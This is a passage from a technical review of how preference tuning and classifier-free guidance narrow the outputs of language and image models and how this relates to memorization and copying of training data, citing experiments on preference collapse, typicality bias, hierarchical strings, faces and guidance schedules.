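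*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) tested the role of the penalty by training language models toward one side of a cultural contrast, such as individualism versus collectivism. Weakening the penalty made the trained side more dominant in answers to neutral questions, as the formula predicts. But the standard training data treated every preference as unanimous, so this result does not show how much training amplifies a slight majority.

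The formula so far favors whatever raters prefer, whether or not it is typical or famous. In the earlier example, 20% of a prompt's outputs show a famous character and 80% show generic figures. If 60% of raters prefer the character, tuning at a β of 0.1 raises its share to about 94%. If 60% prefer a generic figure, the character's share falls to about 0.4%.

### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, introduced the term "preference collapse" for when a tuned model virtually disregards what a minority of raters prefer. They trace this to how the formula uses the original model. Even with a perfect reward model and a β of 1, the tuned model matches the raters' preferences only if the original model was equally likely to give either answer. If the original model favors one answer 99 to 1 and 70% of raters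 prefer the other, the tuned model still gives the first answer about 98% of the time. Replacing the KL penalty with other common measures of distance does not remove the problem.

Complete collapse happens only if the original model almost never gives one of the two answers. Xiao and colleagues looked for such cases by generating two random responses to each prompt with the language model Llama-2-7B. The model's relative probabilities for the two responses were usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were spread more evenly. Xiao and colleagues suspect that length is part of the reason, because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and shrinks quickly as the response gets longer.

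This comparison probably exaggerates the problem for long texts. A model can be a billion times more likely to write one exact story than another and still repeat neither, because it could write so many others. When raters are evenly divided, the formula leaves the original model's variety unchanged, so this kind of collapse is a failure to correct an existing imbalance rather than a loss of variety.

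A small β reduces variety. Xiao and colleagues calculate that when β is 0.1, a preference above 70% becomes a probability above 99%. But they add that real reward models often overfit their training comparisons, and that dividing the reward by β may then partly correct its scale, leaving only a minor bias.

### An objective with one winner

GX-Chen and colleagues go further, arguing that the usual objective specifies a narrow distribution even with unlimited computing power and perfect training. Their claim holds under either of two conditions:

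- The penalty is weak and the rewards differ. At a β of 0.001, which they describe as common, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one of two initially equal outputs about 10^43 times as likely as the other.
- The rewards are equal but the original probabilities are very unequal. The formula then preserves the original ratio at every β, so an uncommon good answer never gains on a common one. Equal rewards are standard in training on mathematics, where every correct answer earns the same score.

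To test the second condition, they trained the language model Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for both. Across a range of penalty weights, all but one of the ordinary runs came to produce only one of the two numbers. In most runs it was 1, which the original model already favored.

This is more collapse than the formula predicts, since equal rewards should have preserved the original ratio. The likely reason is the tie that Lanchantin and colleagues describe. Both numbers earn the same reward, so if chance gives one of them a lead during training, only the weak penalty counteracts that lead. When GX-Chen and colleagues increased the reward for the less likely number by just enough to cancel the original imbalance, many runs produced both numbers about equally often.

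*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) correctly proves that the penalized optimum gives some probability to every output that the original model could produce. It infers from this that the penalty prevents collapse, but the probability can be very small. In the 80 to 20 example at a β of 0.1, the less popular output appears about once in a million attempts.

Researchers also disagree about which part of the objective is to blame. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts the pressure in reward maximization itself, which the penalty merely opposes. Slocum and colleagues blame the penalty because its single weight controls two things, closeness to the original model and the spread of the outputs. They give each its own weight, with α for spread:

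q(x) ∝ p(x)^(β/α) × w(x)^(1/α)

Here w(x) is the share of raters who prefer x. Setting α equal to β recovers ordinary tuning. Setting α to 1 turns a 60 to 40 preference between equally likely outputs into a 60 to 40 split, although in their experiments quality began to fall when α was much larger than β. Both accounts use the same formula for ordinary tuning, so they predict the same results from it, but they propose different remedies.

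### Typicality bias

If tuning is to make outputs more typical, raters must prefer typical outputs. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that they do, citing psychological research in which people liked familiar and easily processed material more and were readier to believe it. They model the reward as

r(x) = true quality of x + α × log p(x)

In this formula α is the strength of typicality bias, the tendency to prefer more expected outputs when quality is equal. The original model's probability p(x) stands in for how expected an output is. Substituting this reward into the optimum gives

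q(x) ∝ p(x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality of x / β)

Among equally good outputs the second factor is constant, so tuning raises the original probabilities to a power greater than 1. Suppose a model gives three equally good one-word answers with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If α is 0.4 and β is 0.1, the power is 5, and the probabilities become about 92%, 7% and 1%. Lowering the temperature to 0.2 would have the same effect on a single token, but tuning applies the power to whole outputs.

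To estimate the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, then checked whether the response to which a base model (one without preference tuning) assigned a higher probability was also rated more helpful. The estimated bias, α, was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An increase of one standard deviation in the difference in probability multiplied the odds of a response being rated more helpful by 1.42 to 1.47.

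These values of α cannot be used directly in the formula. The estimate uses the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response, which is hundreds of times larger for a long answer. It is safer to work with the raters' odds. At a β of 0.1, the optimum raises any multiplier on those odds to the tenth power, so even a modest typicality advantage that multiplies them by 1.42 to 1.47 would make a response 33 to 47 times as likely, relative to its rival, as it was before tuning.

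It may not be entirely a bias. Two equally correct answers may differ in clarity, and clear, fluent writing is likely to be both more probable and more helpful. In a broader check, *Verbalized Sampling* tested five base models on four preference datasets and found that the models assigned the higher probability to the preferred response in 52% to 62% of pairs. That check did not control for correctness, and in one dataset the preferences came from GPT-4 rather than people.

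If raters are biased toward conventional answers, better reward models will not remove that bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve it, and that the effect persists as the preference data grow.

The estimate is weak evidence about famous works, however, because a language model gives high probability both to stock phrasing and to passages it has memorized, and HelpSteer's ratings of ordinary answers do not separate the two. For images, probability is an even poorer measure of what people find typical. The most probable images that Karczewski and colleagues found were blank, blurry or cartoon-like, which is not what a rater who prefers a conventional picture of a lighthouse wants.

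### Frequency and lift

The formulas for guidance and preference tuning are closely related. *Diff-Instruct++* (2024) shows that guidance corresponds to penalized reward maximization with the logarithm of lift as the reward and a guidance scale of 1 + 1/β, so a scale of 7.5 corresponds to a β of about 0.15. Guidance therefore amplifies lift, whereas typicality bias amplifies outputs that are common with the prompt, regardless of how common they are under other prompts.

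For the character who starts with a 20% share, the possible results are very different:

| Kind of sharpening | Character's share |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Guidance at scale 3, character rare without the prompt (0.01% of all images) | 99.4% |
| Guidance at scale 3, character common without the prompt (2% of all images) | 0.4% |
| Typicality bias, power of 3 | 1.5% |
| Raters prefer the character 60 to 40, β = 0.1 | 94% |
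| Raters prefer generic figures 60 to 40, β = 0.1 | 0.4% |

The typicality calculation treats all the generic figures as one output. Splitting them into 80 equally common kinds, as in the earlier example, raises the character's share to 99% instead. For "videogame, plumber", typicality bias could therefore favor Mario even if most of the original model's plumbers were not Mario, provided the others had little in common. A memorized picture could benefit in the same way, because its near-identical copies form one tight cluster while new pictures are scattered.

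### When the reward model's taste takes over

Typicality can also lose to a mild preference for something else. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate the point at which a rarer output with a higher reward catches up with a more common one:

difference in reward = β × log (how many times rarer it was originally)

In their example, the common output has a reward of 0.75 and the rare one a reward of 1. The common output starts out about 6.7 times as likely, but the rare one becomes more likely once β falls below about 0.13. When reward differences are learned from comparisons and β is 0.1, an output that was originally 100 times rarer becomes the more likely one if slightly more than 61% of raters prefer it. At a β of 0.01, slightly more than 51% is enough.

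As β approaches zero, the tuned model concentrates on the highest-reward outputs among those the original model could produce, however improbable they were. That reward may reflect a quirk of the reward model. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) gathers evidence of such quirks in text. In preference datasets, the preferred answer is slightly more often the longer one, and RLHF greatly amplifies this bias. Longer answers generally have lower total probability, so the bias can pull a model away from its most probable outputs. Correcting the reward for one quirk can shift the optimization pressure to another.

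Image reward models can be biased, for example toward glossy pictures. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026) describes an experiment that pushed such a bias to an extreme. Researchers applied the guidance rule to a preference-tuned image model, using the version from before preference tuning in place of the prediction without a prompt. This exaggerates whatever tuning changed. In the target formula, a scale of 3 has the same effect as dividing β by 3. Scales above 1 generally produced the highest rewards and the least faithful images. At large enough scales the pictures became very bright and white, which the researchers presume is why they scored so highly. A nearly white picture is not the prototype for an ordinary prompt and is unlikely to be a copy of a famous picture.

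## Training experiments: are common or rare examples copied first?

Guidance and preference tuning can bring out a copy only if basic training has stored the material for one. Diffusion training encourages this. A denoiser's best prediction is an average of the clean pictures that could have produced the noisy one. With a finite training set, that average approaches a single training picture as the noise disappears, so a network that learned it perfectly would generate only copies.

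Real networks first learn general patterns, which let them produce new pictures, and start copying training examples later. Copying starts sooner in large models and with small training sets. Developers stop training at some point in this process, so the order in which copies appear affects which ones sharpening can amplify in the finished model.

In *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues compare three hypotheses about this order:

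- **Outliers first.** Once a model has learned the general patterns, most of its remaining errors are on unusual examples, so those examples drive further training. Researchers have observed this in classifiers, which sort items into categories. An isolated picture may also be easier to store separately, while tightly clustered pictures can merge into a blend that matches none of them.
- **Common examples first.** Features that recur across many examples push the network in the same direction again and again. The model learns them early and has less left to learn about an example made up of them.
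- **Rarity makes no difference.** Copying sets in across the whole dataset at about the same time. Much earlier research measured only this overall onset.

Sharpening a model toward typical outputs should move it away from its stored copies if it copies outliers first, and toward them if it copies common examples first.

### Strings with common and rare parts

Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues tested this using the Random Hierarchy Model, a set of rules that builds strings by repeatedly replacing each symbol with a pair of others, much as a scene divides into objects and objects into parts. Photographs are poorly suited to this test because nobody can list all the parts of a photograph and say how likely each one was.

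In a small version, the symbol A becomes "df" 60% of the time, "dd" 30% and "fd" 10%. Each d then becomes "hh", "gi" or "hg" with equal probability, and each f becomes "ig", "ii" or "gh", also with equal probability. The string "hhig", which comes from "df", has a probability of 0.6 × 1/3 × 1/3, or about 6.7%. The string "ighh", which comes from "fd", is six times rarer, at about 1.1%, because it depends on a rare rule.

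The full version turned one of six starting symbols into a string of 16 symbols through four rounds of replacement, with four rules for each symbol. This allowed about 6.4 billion valid strings. The rules had unequal probabilities at only one level, and the researchers varied which level that was. They trained diffusion models on 20,000 different strings, so duplication of whole strings could not explain why a model copied some before others.

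They defined complete memorization as the share of generated strings that exactly match a training string. Partial memorization concerns pieces, such as half-strings, and needs a correction because a model that follows the rules fairly will sometimes produce a half-string from the training set anyway. Let p be the share of generated half-strings that occur in the training set, and f the share of all valid half-strings that the training set contains, both counted for a single rule. Then

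λ = (p − f) / (1 − f)

If the training set contains 20% of the valid half-strings and 60% of the generated ones appear in it, λ is 0.5, as if the model copied half the time and sampled fairly otherwise. Any other bias toward the training half-strings would also raise λ, so a positive value doesn't prove copying.

The models first produced valid new strings and then began to reproduce training strings. At each checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), the researchers generated 100,000 strings and noted which training strings appeared for the first time. Strings made of common parts appeared earlier. The average time to first appearance fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of a string's probability. This held for models with 25 million and 409 million parameters.

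Luck is an implausible explanation. In one setting, the four rules had probabilities of 48%, 24%, 16% and 12%, so a fair sampler would produce even the most probable string in only about 0.3% of batches of 100,000. But first appearance measures what a model outputs, which is not quite the same as how firmly it has stored a string. A model that overproduces common parts has more chances to complete a string made of them.

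The model reproduced half-strings before whole strings. λ rose while the model was still producing no complete copies, and it rose fastest for half-strings built with the most frequent rule.

The common-first order disappeared when the unequal rules were at the top of the hierarchy, which the researchers compare to the class of an image. They suggest that the differences there may have been too small to detect at their checkpoints, or that the model never forms a representation of the top symbol because nothing else in the string correlates with it. Rare rules at the top still delayed copying across the whole dataset, and did so more than rare rules at lower levels.

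### Too many common features

Around the time the models began copying, they went through a phase in which the most frequent rule appeared more often in their output than in the training data, and rarer rules appeared less often. The share of valid strings dipped at the same time. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues call this overproduction of common features "slop". The models had no guidance or preference tuning, so basic training alone can make outputs less varied and more typical.

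They suggest that the network reassigns neurons from rare rules to the storage of examples. The dip in valid strings was milder in larger models, as one would expect if this is right. But a lack of raw storage is probably not the reason. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues estimated in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) that GPT-style language models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, 25 million parameters could hold about 90 million bits, while the 20,000 strings contain at most about 650,000. The estimate comes from a different kind of network, but the gap is more than a hundredfold.

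Developers often use early stopping, ending training when the error on held-out examples starts to rise. In the string experiments, this rise generally came before the overproduction, so stopping promptly would have avoided both the overproduction and the copying. But the rise and the overproduction could be close together, so a developer who saves checkpoints too rarely may stop too late.

A smaller model is not a safe alternative. The smallest model reached barely 10% complete memorization after 100,000 passes through the training data, while the largest exceeded 95% within 4,000. But the smallest model still memorized half-strings, favored the most frequent rule more strongly, and spent longer in the overproduction phase.

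### The test on faces

Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues repeated the experiment on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, at 64 by 64 pixels. Each photograph has yes-or-no labels such as "bald" or "wearing lipstick". They used 38 of these labels to estimate how likely each face was, based on how often each attribute occurs and which attributes occur together. They counted a generated face as a copy if its distance to the nearest training photograph was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

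A model with 109 million parameters, trained on 10,000 photographs, reached 29.2% memorization. It reproduced faces with common combinations of attributes earlier than faces with unusual ones. On a subset of 1,000 photographs, memorization reached 98% and common combinations again came first, though the relationship was no longer linear.

The test for copies was probably stricter for common-looking faces, because they tend to have a close second neighbor, so a copy must be especially exact to count. But the evidence is only a correlation, because the researchers did not change how common any attribute was. Faces with common attributes may be simpler to reproduce for some other reason. This is less of a concern in the string experiment, where all the strings have the same length and structure.

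After image quality leveled off and before most of the copying, the model also began to overproduce faces with common attributes. In a smaller model, with 63 million parameters, copying began later and grew more slowly, but this phase of overproduction lasted longer. FID, the standard measure of image quality, worsened during this phase only in the smaller model, so a developer who relied on FID could miss the overproduction in a larger one.

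A separate network labeled the generated faces with an average accuracy of 90.6%. If it tended to assign common attributes to unclear faces, it would have exaggerated the drift. The same phase appeared in the strings, which could be labeled without guesswork.

### Why rare texts seem to come first

Research on language models appears to contradict these results. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues cite three studies as showing that rare or atypical texts are over-represented among memorized ones, but the studies support that claim to very different degrees.

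The clearest support comes from Morris and colleagues, who trained a model with 20 million parameters on short, deduplicated English web texts. The texts with the rarest words were typically the most memorized. Of the twenty most memorized texts, 17 contained Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew, and the model could reproduce one Japanese text in full from a single token.

Their definition of memorization explains much of this. It measures how many fewer bits the trained model needs to encode a text than a reference model trained on much more data. Suppose the reference model can encode an ordinary sentence in 20 bits and a Japanese one in 300. The ordinary sentence can score at most 20, however reliably the trained model reproduces it, while the Japanese one can score up to 300. Morris and colleagues use this comparison because a model can complete predictable text without having stored it. When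 their deduplicated training sets were large enough, models completed training texts at almost the same rate as texts they had not been trained on.

*Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) similarly scores each text by comparing models trained with and without it. Unconventional text, such as tables, multilingual pages and passages in capital letters, scored highest. The hardest texts scored low because even the models trained on them had not learned them well. Rarity therefore raises the score only when models can still learn the text.

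Experiments on classifiers also support the outlier hypothesis. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) found that in a sentiment task, the most memorized negative sentences had a higher share of positive phrases than negative sentences in general (35.8% compared with 23.2%). But the classifier memorized the labels of these unusual sentences, which does not mean that a generator would reproduce the sentences.

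Studies of model outputs give more mixed results. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, gave models the beginning of a training passage and checked whether they continued it exactly for 50 tokens. The passages that models of every size had memorized were mostly unconventional text, such as code, or heavily duplicated text, such as software licenses. But the infrequent training passages that the largest model completed tended to be easy ones.

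Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, gave chat models ordinary requests and searched the web for matches to the answers. The matching 50-character snippets were more predictable than the others. Their median perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, was 281.9, compared with 369.6 for the rest. Some matches were distinctive strings and others were stock phrases, so the study weakly supports the idea that models favor rare text.

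*Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to reconcile these findings. It divides memorized text into recitation of heavily duplicated passages, reconstruction of predictable patterns such as number sequences, and recollection of everything else. Recollection grew from 4.5% of memorized passages in a 70-million-parameter model to 11.3% in a 12-billion-parameter one, so larger models do store more uncommon passages. But among the candidates for recollection, passages without rare tokens were more likely to be memorized. A passage can be rare as a whole and still consist of common parts, like the strings in the Random Hierarchy Model.

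Research on images shows a similar division. Nasr and colleagues tested how easily an attacker could tell whether a small diffusion model had trained on a particular picture, and found that extreme outliers were the easiest to detect. They also tried to make large models reproduce outliers, and recovered 3 of the 500 most unusual pictures from Google's Imagen and none of 10,000 from Stable Diffusion. They did not run the same test on ordinary pictures that occurred only once, so these results do not show whether outliers are easier or harder to copy.

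The dispute therefore seems to come more from definitions than from a difference between text and images. An unusual example changes a model in a way that no other example would, so its influence is easy to detect. A common example is easier for the model to produce because many other examples help it learn the parts. The model's output is the more relevant measure for the effects of sharpening.

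Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues also cite a finding that language models begin to memorize strings sooner when the strings are more random, which may conflict with the common-first result. They leave open whether their own result holds for models that write one token at a time. A random string contains no general pattern to learn, so a model can improve on it only by memorizing it. This might explain the difference, but none of these studies has tested that.

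### Duplication

Repetition of the same item is the best-established cause of copying. Somepalli and colleagues showed that Stable Diffusion could reproduce training images when given captions sampled from the LAION collection. Nasr and colleagues then found that most of the images they could extract had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data. However, they searched only among the most duplicated images, so this figure does not measure how much less often a model copies an image that occurs once.

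They also ran a controlled comparison on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 tiny pictures. Removing 5,275 near-duplicates reduced the number of copied training images from 1,280 to 986, about 23%. Most of the copying therefore had another cause or came from duplicates the search had missed. A different type of image generator, trained on half of the same collection, copied 361 pictures, and 244 of them were among the 1,280. Only about 10 would have overlapped by chance, so some pictures are easier to copy than others for both types of model.

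For text, Carlini and colleagues found that the chance of exact reproduction rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of copies. One exception shows that content matters too. In the T5 model, passages that occurred 138 to 158 times were memorized more often than those that occurred 159 to 196 times. The less frequent group consisted mainly of blank space, which is easy to predict.

Prashanth and colleagues found that extra copies had a smaller effect. Once a passage had more than five duplicates, further repetition hardly affected whether the model memorized it. They studied models trained on deduplicated data and accounted for other properties of the text, which may explain the difference.

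Later research has also identified causes of memorization other than repetition. *On Memorization in Diffusion Models* reports that giving training images random labels can substantially increase memorization. This may be because a label shared by few images helps the model single them out. Prashanth and colleagues suggest that something similar happens with text, where an unpredictable opening often has only one continuation and so identifies it. A distinctive caption could identify its image in the same way.

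The string experiment also shows that removing duplicate items is not enough to prevent copying if the remaining items share parts, as the carpet advertisements do. Di, Lu and colleagues point out in *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models* that existing detection methods miss this copying when it is confined to small regions of an image.

### Common does not mean famous

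In the string experiment, "common" describes the parts of an item, and every item occurs once, so nothing corresponds to the *Mona Lisa*, a single picture that appears repeatedly in a training set. The face experiment has the same limitation more obviously. Everyone in CelebA is a celebrity, but the likelihood estimate depends on attributes such as hair color, not on how well known the person is.

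Fame could still lead to copying if famous images are duplicated more often in the training data. Of the images that Nasr and colleagues extracted from Stable Diffusion, 58% were photographs with a recognizable person as the main subject. But 17% were products for sale, which are often duplicated without being famous. The evidence on artworks addresses more directly whether a famous work's distinctiveness matters in addition to its number of copies.

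The scale of the experiments also limits what they can show about commercial models. The larger face model was still at an early stage of copying after 10,000 passes through its training set. Developers usually make far fewer passes through web-scale collections, so a picture that occurs only once gets much less exposure. The common-first order may apply mainly to pictures with many near-duplicates, or to parts that many pictures share.

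Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues do not report using guidance or preference tuning. Their results make it plausible that pushing a model toward typical outputs would also push it toward stored copies, since typical items are reproduced first. But a model in the overproduction phase has stored mostly parts of examples. That push might complete the parts into copies, or it might only produce more new combinations of the same common features.

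## Experiments that change the guidance setting

Because guidance acts only during generation, researchers can keep the model, the prompts and even the starting noise the same, and change only the strength of guidance or the steps where it applies. These experiments support the first part of the argument, that sharpening reduces variety. They also show that guidance helps a model reproduce pictures it has memorized, mainly by acting on the early steps. But most of the copying experiments use training captions, often ones known to trigger copies, so they are weaker evidence about generic prompts.

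### Less variety, but around which center?

In *Diversity and Diffusion*, Marwood, Baluja and Alon (2023) investigated why classifiers trained on generated pictures do badly on real photographs. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to generate 1,250 pictures for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, once at the default guidance scale of 7.5 and once at 2.5. To measure variety, they converted the pictures into CLIP features, found the center of each class and averaged the squared distances from it. They also trained a classifier on each set and tested it on real photographs.

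| Training pictures | Spread within a class (× 10⁻⁵) | Accuracy on real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Generated at scale 7.5 | 1.23 | 26.3% |
| Generated at scale 2.5 | 2.05 | 43.4% |
| Generated from varied prompts | 2.49 | 45.3% |
| Real photographs | 2.98 | 80.8% |

At a guidance scale of 7.5, the generated pictures had 41% of the spread of real photographs. At 2.5 they had 69%, and the classifier trained on them was much more accurate. For the third set, the researchers gave every picture its own prompt, with random modifiers such as "ugly", "small" or "overexposed", which increased variety further. With guidance turned off (a scale of 1), the pictures were largely incoherent, and a classifier trained on them did substantially worse than the others.

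Stronger guidance also made the pictures easier to recognize. A classifier trained on real photographs identified 72.2% of the pictures generated at a guidance setting of 7.5 and 59.2% of those generated at 2.5. The lift formula predicts this because it favors pictures from which an observer could guess the prompt.

These results do not show that the pictures gathered around a prototype, because spread is measured from the center of the generated pictures, which may be far from the average real photograph of the class. Marwood and colleagues describe the pictures at 7.5 as very well lit, highly saturated and professionally composed, which ImageNet's photographs are not. That looks more like the overshoot in the sunset example than convergence on an average. They also found that the distance between the centers of the generated and real sets correlated strongly with classifier accuracy, so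 the position of the pictures matters as well as their spread.

Guidance could cause such a difference in position, but so could an ambiguous class name, because the model may associate a word with a different meaning from the one the dataset's builders intended. ImageNet's class "drake" contains male ducks, but Stable Diffusion drew the musician Drake. The model produced a famous subject instead of an ordinary one, but this does not show that guidance was responsible. Marwood and colleagues dealt with ambiguous names by rewording 105 prompts rather than changing the guidance scale. Their measurements do not show whether a higher scale by itself moves pictures toward or away from the average real picture of their class.

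### Guidance in the early steps

In 2024, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues proposed applying guidance only within a limited interval of generation steps. Jain and colleagues cite their paper as one of several on variety and image quality that found strong guidance harmful in the first steps. In mathematical work on guidance, Jin and colleagues predict that strong early guidance removes whole kinds of output, and Backour and colleagues found that guidance at high noise, early in generation, made the FID worse.

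One experiment by Jain and colleagues shows how much the first steps matter. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on Imagenette, meaning they continued its training on a set of photographs from ten ImageNet classes. The fine-tuned model produced pictures that resembled the training photographs but were not always copies. They numbered noise levels from 1,000 (pure noise) down to 0 and tried switching guidance on partway through. Before the switch, they set the guidance scale to 0, so the prompt had no effect.

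With guidance from the beginning, the FID was 43.4 and the 95th percentile of the SSCD scores was 0.37. Starting guidance at noise level 700 improved both, to 38.9 and 0.30. Starting at 600 reduced the similarity further, to 0.28, but raised the FID to 45.7. In this model, leaving guidance out of roughly the first third of the process reduced similarity to the training set with little or no loss of quality.

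### The gap that marks a memorized prompt

In *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2024), Wen and colleagues showed that the gap between a model's predictions with and without the prompt is unusually large for memorized prompts, and that this gap can be used to detect them at the first denoising step.

The first step starts from pure noise, so without a prompt the model predicts only a vague average of all pictures. Given "a lighthouse", it can predict only a vague average of lighthouses, which is not very different. Given the caption of a memorized picture, however, it can already predict that picture. This is far from the prediction without a prompt, so the same guidance scale pushes the image much harder than it would for an ordinary prompt.

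A developer can use the gap to detect likely copying before generating the rest of the image. In *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models*, Joo, Kim and colleagues (2026) chose a threshold that would flag 5% of ordinary prompts, then applied a remedy for copying only to flagged prompts. The average SSCD score on 500 memorized prompts fell from 0.55 to 0.35. Applying the remedy to every prompt lowered it to 0.21, so the threshold had missed a substantial part of the copying.

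Wen and colleagues' remedy adjusts the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model until the gap falls below a chosen target. This weakens the signal that guidance amplifies but also changes what the model is asked to draw.

### The attraction basin

Jain and colleagues explain copying in terms of attraction basins. A noisy image at a given noise level is inside a training picture's basin if applying guidance from that point on will almost certainly produce a close match to the picture. They describe the basin as wide at the start of generation and narrower later. For a memorized prompt, nearly every starting noise lies inside it.

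Jain and colleagues demonstrated this with a memorized headline about the musician St. Vincent's radio show. They generated the image in 50 steps, starting with guidance off and switching it on at a different point in each run. Switching it on at noise level 779 or earlier produced the memorized picture, but switching it on one step later, at 759, produced a new one. Just before that point, the gap between the two predictions fell steeply from a high level. They call this the transition point. With guidance on from the beginning, the gap stayed high throughout, which suggests that the image never left the basin.

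In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the transition point depended on both the prompt and the starting noise. It was about 800 in one example and 650 in another. In a version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 fine-tuned on only 10,000 images, it was about 500 for all of them.

This suggests a simple remedy, delayed guidance:

1. Start with a guidance scale of 0, but compute the predictions with and without the prompt anyway.
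2. Track the size of the gap between them at each step.
3. When the gap has passed its first low point, switch to the normal scale for the remaining steps.

The procedure needs no extra computation, since ordinary guidance already requires both predictions. However, if the transition comes late, too few steps remain for the prompt to take effect. Jain and colleagues therefore added opposite guidance, which uses a negative scale before the transition. If the predictions for a pixel are 0.20 without the prompt and 0.30 with it, a scale of −7.5 gives 0.20 − 7.5 × 0.10 = −0.55. The negative scale pushes the image away from the memorized picture, so it leaves the basin sooner.

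The table gives SSCD scores for three tests. For the second test, the researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 200 examples repeated 200 times each and 120,000 examples that each appeared once.

| Test | Score | Normal guidance | Delayed | Opposite, then normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on 10,000 images | 95th percentile | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Fine-tuned with repeated examples | Mean | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
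| Fine-tuned with repeated examples | 95th percentile | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| 500 memorized prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Mean | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| 500 memorized prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 95th percentile | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The average scores fell by about half, but the highest scores hardly changed. On the 500 prompts that Stable Diffusion 1.4 had memorized in its original training, one picture in twenty still scored about 0.87 or higher after either remedy. Pictures also matched their prompts somewhat less well, with CLIP similarity falling from 0.314 to 0.287 under opposite guidance.

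Transition points occur only for memorized prompts. For other prompts, the gap is small and almost flat throughout, with no sudden drop, so a developer has to detect memorization before using the remedy. The basin explains how guidance makes a model reproduce the picture paired with a memorized caption, but not why a prompt like "a lighthouse" would produce a famous picture, unless the model has memorized that pairing too.

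The experiment also changes two things at once, because delaying guidance removes both the prompt and its exaggeration from the early steps. Separating their effects requires a run at a guidance scale of 1, which keeps the prompt without exaggerating it.

### Copying without guidance

*You Don't Need All That Attention* compares guidance scales of 1, 4, 7 and 7.5. Lowering the scale reduced copying, but at a scale of 1 the average SSCD score was still 0.571, above the usual threshold for copying. The prompt was therefore enough to reproduce much of what the model had memorized, even without guidance to strengthen its effect.

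In the main experiment, 72 prompts for verbatim copies had an average score of 0.875 at a guidance scale of 7.5. The test at lower scales likely used the same prompts, and if so, turning guidance off reduced the score by about a third. That probably overstates the effect a little, because the researchers had kept only prompts that scored above 0.7 in an earlier run. Some of those scores will have been high by chance and would have fallen in a second run even at the same guidance scale.

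At a scale of 1, CLIP similarity between picture and prompt worsened from the main experiment's 0.346 to 0.280, while the FID improved from 243 to 195. Part of the drop in CLIP similarity may reflect the loss of copies, because a memorized picture usually fits its own caption well. As noted earlier, copying can make the FID misleadingly good, but only when the comparison set contains the copied pictures. Here the researchers compared the output with 10,000 other images from LAION, and a model that repeats a few pictures matches such a broad collection poorly.

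### From the first step to the finished copy

Kim, Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Diffusion Models Memorize*, worked out how guidance turns an early prediction into a copy. Let μ be the average of all training pictures and x* the memorized one, both in the compressed form that Stable Diffusion works with. At the first step the prediction without a prompt is close to μ, since pure noise gives no information about the picture. With a memorized prompt, the prediction is close to x*. Inserting both into the guidance rule gives

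first guided prediction ≈ μ + s × (x* − μ)

A guidance scale of 7.5 multiplies every difference between the memorized picture and the average by 7.5. If a value is 0 on average and 0.2 in the memorized picture, the guided prediction is 1.5.

The program then removes a little noise in the direction of this exaggerated prediction, and the model makes both of its next predictions from the resulting image. The prompt can now indirectly influence the prediction made without it, because the image already contains traces of the memorized picture. As the traces become stronger, that prediction also approaches x*.

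That is how the process can end in a faithful copy and not a caricature. At the last step,

error in the finished picture = error of the prediction with the prompt + (s − 1) × (prediction with the prompt − prediction without it)

Once both predictions match the memorized picture, guidance has no difference to amplify. If they still differ, a higher guidance scale increases the error. A difference of 0.02 adds 0.04 to the error at a scale of 3 and 0.13 at 7.5.

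Kim and colleagues tested this account on 446 captions and their training pictures from Webster's collection. They generated 20 images for each caption with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and counted a caption as memorized if at least one image scored above 0.7 on SSCD. By this measure, 135 captions were memorized. The first prediction with the prompt was closer to the training picture for these captions than for the other 311, and the first guided prediction was closer to the exaggerated version of that picture. The error of the prompted prediction then dropped sharply within a few steps for the memorized captions, whereas it tended to grow for the others. Images in which the prompt had a larger indirect effect on the unprompted prediction tended to be closer copies.

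These runs support the proposed mechanism, but they all used a guidance scale of 7.5, so they do not measure how copying changes with the scale. The mechanism also depends on the model having already learned the pair of caption and picture so well that it can predict the picture from noise, because guidance only amplifies that memory.

On this account, the two predictions may agree either because both match the memorized picture or because neither does. For captions that the model had not memorized, the gap between the predictions was smaller over most of the process, even though the predictions were further from the training pictures.

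### Starting noise and steep landscapes

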